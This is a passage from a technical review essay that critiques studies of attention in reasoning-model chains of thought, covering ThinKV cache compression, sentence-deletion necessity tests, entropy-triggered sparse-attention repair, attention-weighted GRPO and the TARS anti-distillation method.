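When Bogdan's group replaced an expression of uncertainty, the model usually wrote another expression of uncertainty with a different meaning. Their score therefore mostly reflects what the model has doubts about, such as leading zeros or arithmetic, and not whether it has doubts at all. ThinKV's test compares a trace that contains a transition with one that doesn't. It could easily be true that having a doubt at a given point makes little difference on average, while having the right doubt makes a large one. (In the much smaller model that Zhuang and colleagues tested, doubt identified by keywords rarely recurred, so replacement may not work the same way in every model.)

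The result also depends on what happens to the text after a removed segment, which Ramachandran and colleagues don't specify. If the later text stays, removing a transition should have little effect because the new approach it led to is still there, but removing a calculation could delete a number that the answer depends on. This would produce ThinKV's ranking even if transitions had been essential when the model wrote them. If the model instead rewrites the rest of the trace, it can restore the doubt or calculation that was removed. The endless loops suggest that the model continued writing after at least some removals.

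Bogdan's two methods ranked calculation differently with the same model, traces and labels, which shows how much such choices can matter. The conflict between the two studies is therefore weak evidence that either is wrong, but it does mean that ThinKV's result cannot safely be summarised as "transitions are unimportant".

Both papers use R1-Qwen-14B, so a direct comparison is possible. Researchers could label Bogdan's 20 traces by both text and sparsity, then apply both kinds of removal to the same sentences and segments. If sparsity-labelled transitions still ranked last under Bogdan's method, the labels would probably explain the disagreement. If they ranked higher, the method of removal would explain it.

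### Deleting and shuffling steps

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) uses a simpler form of removal. Basu and Chakraborty delete one sentence from a chain of thought, give the model the question and the remaining sentences, and ask for the answer again. They measure necessity, the share of deletions that change the answer, and sufficiency, how often a single sentence is enough to recover the original answer.

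For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces, necessity was 91% on school mathematics problems and 40% on judging whether film reviews are positive or negative. OpenAI's o4-mini reached 88% on both tasks, while several general-purpose models were below 10%. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that models trained to reason by reinforcement learning depend on their written steps, and that the reasoning of most other models is largely decorative.

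The figures for o4-mini are hard to accept. Film reviews have only two labels, so random guesses would match the original answer about half the time. Yet deleting one sentence changed the answer 88% of the time, and a single sentence recovered it only 1.6% of the time. Either the model consistently switched to the opposite label, or many of its responses contained no readable answer and were counted as changes. The second explanation seems more likely, and unreadable responses could also have inflated the results on other tasks.

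Low necessity is ambiguous too. If a chain contains just two complete routes to the answer, deleting any one sentence leaves at least one route intact, so necessity is zero. Redundancy could therefore explain GPT-5.4's score of 0.1% on film reviews, although Basu and Chakraborty reject this explanation because they argue it would take a thousand independent lines of reasoning. Models often repeat and recheck results in long traces, so deleting single sentences is likely to underestimate how much they use their reasoning.

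Deletion also can't remove reasoning that a model does without writing it down.

Basu and Chakraborty tested whether models attend to the content of their reasoning by comparing attention to real chains of thought with attention to the same chains with their sentences shuffled. They measured attention from the final-answer token in three models, with 50 examples per task. The table shows the gap in attention between real and shuffled chains, in percentage points.

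| Task | R1-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 19 | 11 | 3 |
| Science questions | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Commonsense questions | 8 | 15 | 3 |
| School mathematics | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Medical questions | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Average | 9.8 | 10.0 | 2.8 |

Basu and Chakraborty treat gaps of at least seven points as a sign that the model processes the meaning of its steps. They report that the gaps are largest in the DeepSeek model, but this is true only for film reviews. On average, the DeepSeek model and Qwen3-8B have almost identical gaps, and Qwen3-8B has the larger gap on two of the five tasks. Both differ clearly from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, which suggests that size matters more than reasoning training. The paper also doesn't define the "attention drop" from which it calculates the gaps, so their size is hard to interpret.

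The last sentence of a chain often states the answer, and shuffling usually moves it further from the final-answer token. If the model attends mainly to that sentence, the move alone could produce a gap, even if the model doesn't follow the order of the argument. Shuffling every sentence except the last would test this explanation.

Qwen3-0.6B had no gap on school mathematics, yet deleting a sentence from its reasoning changed its answer 55% of the time. If both measurements are sound, the model's answers depended on the content of its reasoning even though its overall attention to the reasoning was the same in either order. As with the problem from 2019, the total attention weight on a passage doesn't show what information the model uses from it.

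The same caution applies to a smaller measurement in the paper, on 15 problems with R1-Qwen-1.5B. There, 29% of the final-answer token's attention went to the chain of thought and 71% to the question. Basu and Chakraborty connect this with evidence that models retrieve answers directly from memory. But much of the question's share may have gone to an attention sink at the start of the text, so researchers should measure the split again without sinks.

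## What compression and training results add

Engineers have built systems that use these attention patterns, and the results are another kind of evidence. If deleting the text that a signal marks as unimportant does less harm than deleting text at random, the signal carries information about importance, but this doesn't show that the signal is named correctly. ThinKV would write the same text if its three types were called A, B and C, because it uses only the thresholds and a ranking of the types.

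### What ThinKV does with a label

ThinKV's labels affect storage in two ways. First, they determine how precisely each token is stored. Ramachandran and colleagues originally planned to store reasoning tokens at 8 bits per number, execution tokens at 4 and transition tokens at 2. Reasoning tokens worked about as well at 4 bits, so the final system uses 4 bits for reasoning and execution tokens and 2 for transition tokens.

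ThinKV also uses the labels to decide what to delete and when. Each time a transition segment ends, it cuts every earlier segment to the next size on a fixed schedule, from 128 tokens to 64, then 32, 16, 8 and 4. It groups a segment's keys into clusters and keeps one token from each, so the remaining tokens differ from one another. If the cache still exceeds its budget, for example during a long stretch without transitions, ThinKV trims the oldest segment of the least important type.

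If every third segment were a transition, this schedule would leave roughly 1,000 of the 9,020 tokens in an average-length AIME trace by the end of its 70 or so segments. That is close to the 1,024-token budget the team uses most. The amount of text ThinKV deletes therefore depends heavily on how often segments are labelled as transitions, whether or not those labels are correct.

ThinKV gives reasoning and execution segments the same precision and trimming schedule. It treats them differently only when the cache is over budget, when it trims one type before the other. Its accuracy is therefore mostly a test of separating transitions from everything else, and is little evidence of whether reasoning and execution are distinct types.

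### Accuracy with a small cache

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-20B scored 77.8% with the full cache and 76.4% with ThinKV. The team also tested the two parts of the system separately.

| Setting | Tokens kept | Average bits per number | Accuracy | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | All | Full precision | 77.8% | 1.0 |
| Lower precision only | All | 3.5 | 77.8% | 1.1 |
| Deletion only | 2,048 | Full precision | 77.8% | 1.27 |
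| Deletion only | 1,024 | Full precision | 76.9% | 1.48 |
| Deletion only | 512 | Full precision | 62.5% | 1.78 |
| Both | 1,024 | 3.8 | 76.4% | 1.51 |

Lower precision by itself did not reduce scores, and deletion reduced them only slightly until the budget fell to 512 tokens. Results for other models are similar. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS-120B lost 1.9 points on LiveCodeBench at its high reasoning setting, and Qwen3-8B lost 2.2.

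Across the AIME and LiveCodeBench tests, the 1,024-token cache used less than 3.67% of the memory of a full cache. On AIME, keeping 1,024 of 9,020 tokens leaves 11.4% of the cache, and storing those tokens at 3.4 bits instead of 16 reduces that to about 2.4%. If ThinKV stored every kept token at 4 bits regardless of its label, the figure would be 2.8%. Most of the saving therefore comes from deleting tokens and storing all the remaining ones at lower precision, and only a small part comes from giving transitions fewer bits.

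The main comparison is with R-KV, which scores individual tokens by the attention they receive and how much they duplicate other tokens, and doesn't use thought types. The table shows R1-Llama-8B's accuracy on AIME, which was 50.0% with the full cache.

| Token budget | R-KV | ThinKV |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 40.0% | 46.7% |
| 1,024 | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| 2,048 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

ThinKV did better at the two smaller budgets and used fewer bits per token. But the AIME set has only 30 problems, so the 3.3-point gap at 1,024 tokens equals one problem. The scores are averages over eight attempts per problem, which reduces the noise from random sampling but not the uncertainty from the small number of problems.

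The two systems also differ in ways unrelated to thought types. ThinKV always keeps at least four tokens from every segment, so it retains a small sample of the whole trace, while R-KV has no such rule. Number format also affects accuracy. When Ramachandran's group replaced ThinKV's special 4-bit and 2-bit formats with ordinary integers, R1-Llama-8B's accuracy fell by 3.3 points on AIME and 3.6 on LiveCodeBench. These drops are as large as ThinKV's lead over R-KV at 1,024 tokens.

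The speed results are even weaker evidence about the labels. On an A100 processor, ThinKV generated 8,412 tokens per second, against 2,321 for the faster version of R-KV, mostly because its smaller cache let it handle 711 outputs at once, compared with 268 for R-KV. When both handled the same number of outputs with similar compression, ThinKV was about 1.5 times as fast. This remaining advantage came from reusing the memory of deleted tokens in place, whereas R-KV spends time moving the surviving tokens together.

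### What the ablations change

An ablation removes or alters one part of a system to see what that part contributes. Ablations on R1-Llama-8B led ThinKV to use three thought types and four calibration layers. Using all 32 layers instead of four lowered accuracy.

The layer result is the best evidence in the paper that the labels matter. If they were irrelevant, measuring them from badly chosen layers would not reduce accuracy. But a different set of layers may also produce a different number of transition labels, and more transition labels cause more of the cache to be deleted. If averaging over all 32 layers raised the share of transitions from 30% to 50%, accuracy could fall because the cache was smaller, even if the labels were just as accurate. To rule this out, the comparison would need to hold the share of each label constant.

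Varying the number of types has a similar problem, because using fewer than three also switches off the trimming after transitions. Two extra runs would separate the two changes. One would use two types but let the high-sparsity type trigger trimming. The other would keep all three types for precision but trim at fixed intervals, with the same average frequency as before. If the second run matched the full system, timing the trimming to follow transitions would contribute little.

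The update-interval test is ambiguous in the same way. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell when ThinKV updated its labels less often than every 128 tokens. Ramachandran and colleagues attribute the drop to missed changes of thought type, but longer intervals also create longer segments and change when trimming happens.

A separate experiment supports the ranking of segment types more directly. In R1-Llama-70B, the team lowered the precision of the keys or the values for one type of segment and kept everything else at 8 bits. Transition segments tolerated very low precision, and execution segments remained stable down to 4 bits. The keys of reasoning segments were considerably more sensitive. This result is useful because the definitions of the labels do not guarantee it. A label describes how a segment attends to earlier text, while the damage from lower precision depends on how later text uses that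 segment.

The comparison still needs a control for the number of tokens of each type. If transitions make up 30% of the tokens and reasoning segments 50%, lowering the precision of all the transitions affects fewer tokens, so it should do less damage anyway. Lowering the precision of equal numbers of tokens at similar positions would show whether the type itself makes a difference.

### The missing run with scrambled labels

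Ramachandran and colleagues do not report a run with random or shuffled labels. Such a run would be the simplest way to find out what the labels contribute, because it would change only the labels.

Drawing each label independently would not be a fair control, since real labels may come in runs. Researchers could instead apply the sequence of labels from one problem's trace to a different problem. This keeps realistic proportions and run lengths but breaks the connection with the text. There are three informative outcomes:

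- If accuracy stayed at 76.4%, the labels would contribute nothing measurable, and the credit would belong to the deletion schedule, the clustering and the number formats.
- If accuracy fell, the labels would carry information that helps compression.
- If labels from keywords or from position in the trace did as well as the real ones, attention would have no advantage over simpler signals.

Even the second outcome would not confirm that the names are right. Suppose high sparsity marks prose and low sparsity marks equations. Deleting more of the prose and keeping the equations might preserve accuracy well, and scrambling the labels would reduce it. The labels would then mark a useful distinction, but "doubt" would still be the wrong description of what the system detects.

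The compressor also worked without labels in the essay-writing test on ordinary language models, so good results under heavy compression are not by themselves evidence for thought types.

### Sparse attention without thought types

Other systems handle reasoning traces well without dividing them into types. In *Less Is More*, Yang and colleagues describe LessIsMore, which chooses one set of tokens for all the heads in a layer to attend to. It relies on the observation that the important tokens are mostly the same across heads and change slowly. They report that it runs reasoning models up to 1.6 times faster while matching or beating the models' original accuracy on mathematics, science and programming problems.

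LessIsMore has an easier task than ThinKV in one respect. It reads only a small part of the cache but keeps all of it, so it can still use a skipped token later. ThinKV deletes tokens permanently, so the success of LessIsMore doesn't show that ThinKV could delete as much without its labels.

If each transition sharply reduced the influence of earlier text, as in ThinKV's account, the set of important tokens should change quickly at transitions. That is compatible with the slow change observed, because a set that changes slowly on average could still change abruptly a few times. Researchers could check whether it does so at transitions by comparing the overlap between successive sets there with the overlap elsewhere.

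A method for studying attention, described in *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), discards even more of the links between tokens. It divides the text into blocks of 32 tokens and lets each block attend to only a fixed number of earlier blocks in each head. It then searches for the smallest number that leaves the model's next two tokens unchanged. In traces of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens from R1-Qwen-1.5B, this removed 97% to 99% of the attention links. A token in a 10,000-token trace has 5,000 earlier tokens on average, so it kept links to roughly 50 to 150 of them.

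Matching only two tokens is a very weak test, because those tokens may complete a common phrase or an equation whose result the model has just written, and predicting them then takes little of the earlier trace. A mask that preserves them could still change the solution a hundred tokens later. The result shows that short stretches of output often depend on few links, but it doesn't show that a model could solve whole problems with 1% to 3% of them.

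Attention still peaked at particular blocks after pruning, which suggests that the receiver-head pattern doesn't depend on thousands of tiny weights. But Rosser and colleagues found receiver heads harder to identify in longer contexts, and different heads stood out at different lengths. Attention peaked at planning, uncertainty and self-checking in longer traces, but mostly at calculation in shorter ones. At every length, the problem setup and the final answer received the most attention, which the team attributes to attention sinks and the tendency to attend to nearby text. Any system that selects sentences by receiver-head score would have to account for these shifts.

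### Uncertain steps need an accurate cache

A study of where sparse attention causes damage makes the weakness of a two-token test clearer. In *Sparse Attention with Entropy-Triggered KV Refresh*, Guan, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 with full attention except at chosen steps. At those steps, the model predicted the next token as if it had used Quest's sparse attention, with a budget of 448 tokens, throughout its response. It then returned to the full, undamaged cache, so only the chosen token could affect what followed.

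When the researchers did this at the 14.7% of steps where next-token entropy was 0.5 or higher, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 71.7%. Doing it at a similar number of random steps gave 81.1%. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% has an entropy of about 0.5, so the threshold includes many moderately uncertain steps.

Part of this difference follows from how sampling works. Suppose an error lowers the leading token's score by 0.5 relative to its only rival. A leading token with a probability of 99% falls to 98.4%, so the model will still almost always write it. One with a probability of 50% falls to 38%. The same error therefore changes the text far more often at an uncertain step than at a confident one, even if attention works the same way at both.

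Guan and colleagues also separated two sources of error at the uncertain steps. One is reading only a few tokens at the current step. The other is reading keys and values that earlier sparse steps have distorted.

| Keys and values from earlier steps | Full attention at the current step | Sparse attention at the current step |
|---|---|---|
| Computed with full attention | 82.5% | 81.3% |
| Computed with sparse attention | 74.5% | 71.7% |

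Reading few tokens lowered the score by only 1.2 points when those tokens had accurate keys and values. An inaccurate history lowered it by 8.0 points, even when the model could attend to all of it. Uncertain steps therefore need an accurate record of the text so far, but they don't seem to need unusually wide attention. The result on attention width is compatible with ThinKV's finding of concentrated attention in segments it labels as doubt.

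The researchers used this in a system called SparseRepairer. It runs with sparse attention until next-token entropy reaches a threshold, then recomputes the recent keys and values with full attention before choosing the token. With the threshold at 0.5, "But" at the start of a line was 9.7 times as common just before a repair as elsewhere, "check" was 7.4 times as common, and the digit 2 was less than half as common.

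This suggests that a model's needs vary with what it is doing. Points where it objects or checks are more sensitive to errors than points in the middle of a calculation. It also complicates any simple link between wide attention and need. ThinKV's execution segments have the widest attention, but steps that follow digits are rarely uncertain, so they probably tolerate some error.

The variation is much faster than ThinKV's, however. In Qwen3-4B, SparseRepairer repaired the cache on about 6% of steps, or about eight times in every 128 tokens. Full stops, commas and "the" preceded far more repairs than "But" did, because they are so common. Segments could still differ in how many sensitive steps they contain. Researchers could test this by repeating Guan and colleagues' intervention with ThinKV's labels in place of entropy. They would apply sparse attention only in segments of one type and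 compare the damage with that from random segments of the same length.

Unlike the ThinKV team, Guan's group ran a control with random timing. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results on MATH-500.

| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 86.2% | 5,213 |
| Sparse attention, no repair | 67.6% | 13,025 |
| Repair at random steps | 82.4% | 7,884 |
| Repair at uncertain steps, same frequency | 85.6% | 6,624 |

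Repairing at random steps achieved more than four fifths of the 18-point improvement, and choosing uncertain steps added 3.2 points. Without the random-step control, readers could easily have credited the whole improvement to entropy. ThinKV's results may divide similarly between the general method and the signal that guides it, but nobody has measured the split.

The same study shows how unreliable small AIME comparisons can be. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B scored 60.0% with full attention and 73.3% with SparseRepairer, which approximates full attention. The approximation is unlikely to be that much better than the original, so most of the 13-point gap is probably noise.

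### Training on attention signals

Attention can also guide training, as Li and colleagues showed with their preplan and anchor tokens. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each problem. An answer's advantage is

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Ordinary GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Li's group multiplied it by 1.5 for tokens that their attention scores selected, so those tokens received more credit for a correct answer and more blame for a wrong one.

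For example, if two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A selected token has an advantage of 2.60 in a correct answer and −0.87 in a wrong one. The model gets no reward simply for producing a planning or anchor token.

The baselines give the same extra weight to random tokens or to tokens with high next-token entropy. Scores are percentages, and the two mathematics columns average five benchmarks.

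| Extra weight on | Countdown (arithmetic puzzle) | General questions | Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics, Qwen3-4B, long responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tokens (GRPO) | 52.6 | 48.0 | 39.4 | 44.8 |
| Random tokens | 55.0 | 47.8 | 39.6 | 44.7 |
| High-entropy tokens | 57.7 | 48.0 | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| Preplan tokens | 59.9 | 50.0 | 41.3 | 47.2 |
| Anchor tokens | 60.4 | 49.6 | 42.1 | 47.1 |
| Both, with some credit moved from anchors to preplans | 63.1 | 50.1 | 43.2 | 47.3 |

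The attention signals beat both controls in every column. Giving extra weight to the lowest-scoring 40% of tokens under the combined method reduced Qwen3-8B's average to 32.5%, well below ordinary GRPO. Giving extra weight to all tokens produced an average of 39.8%, so larger updates alone don't explain the gain. These controls are good evidence that attention scores help identify which tokens are worth reinforcing.

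The size of the gain is less certain. The combined method reached 43.2% with the top 40% of tokens, but only 40.6% with the top 20% and 40.2% with the top 60%. A sharp peak at one setting can arise by chance, and the team compared settings on the same benchmarks it used for the final results.

The controls don't test whether the labels "preplan" and "anchor" are accurate either. Tokens that later text attends to may include more numbers, names and sentence boundaries than randomly chosen tokens do. A further control could select tokens of the same types with low attention scores. If it worked equally well, a list of token types would be enough to guide training.

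Most of these models also started without reasoning training. The exception, R1-Llama-8B, improved from 47.3% to 49.3% on a different set of five benchmarks, but its responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, far shorter than its usual traces on hard problems. The gains are therefore evidence of a signal at the scale of tokens and phrases, but not that long traces consist of phases with different levels of sparsity.

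### Deleting sentences to hinder imitation

Others can use a model's reasoning traces to train a cheaper copy of it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* presents TARS, a method that makes traces less useful for this by deleting up to 30 sentences from each one. The deletion happens after the original model has produced its answer, so it doesn't change that model's accuracy. If removing the sentences that receiver heads attend to most harmed the copy more than removing other sentences did, those sentences would matter for learning to reason.

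However, TARS selects sentences for deletion mainly by category. It deletes expressions of uncertainty first, then plans, then self-checks, and uses receiver-head scores only to order sentences within each category. At the rates in the 20 traces that Bogdan and colleagues labelled, an average trace would have about 20 expressions of uncertainty. A budget of 20 deletions would then remove all of them, whatever their scores, and leave every plan in place.

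The paper includes a comparison with randomly chosen sentences and concludes from it that the choice of sentences matters. ThinKV lacks this kind of control, but the comparison can't separate the effect of category from that of attention. To separate them, one would compare deleting high-scoring sentences with deleting low-scoring sentences from the same category, removing the same number of tokens each time.

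Accuracy fell for some students trained on mathematics traces, but not for those trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects. On school mathematics problems, the larger budgets removed so much that a language model judging the traces gave them close to the minimum quality score. A student may learn badly from such traces simply because they contain too little reasoning to copy.

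A smaller experiment in the paper is more informative about attention. It compared how R1-Qwen-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, a model without reasoning training, ranked the sentences of the same mathematics traces by receiver-head score. The rankings had a correlation of 0.70 before the Llama model was trained on any of the traces and 0.78 afterwards. Most of the agreement between the two model families therefore existed without shared reasoning training. It probably reflects features of the text, such as position and wording, that attract attention in many language models.
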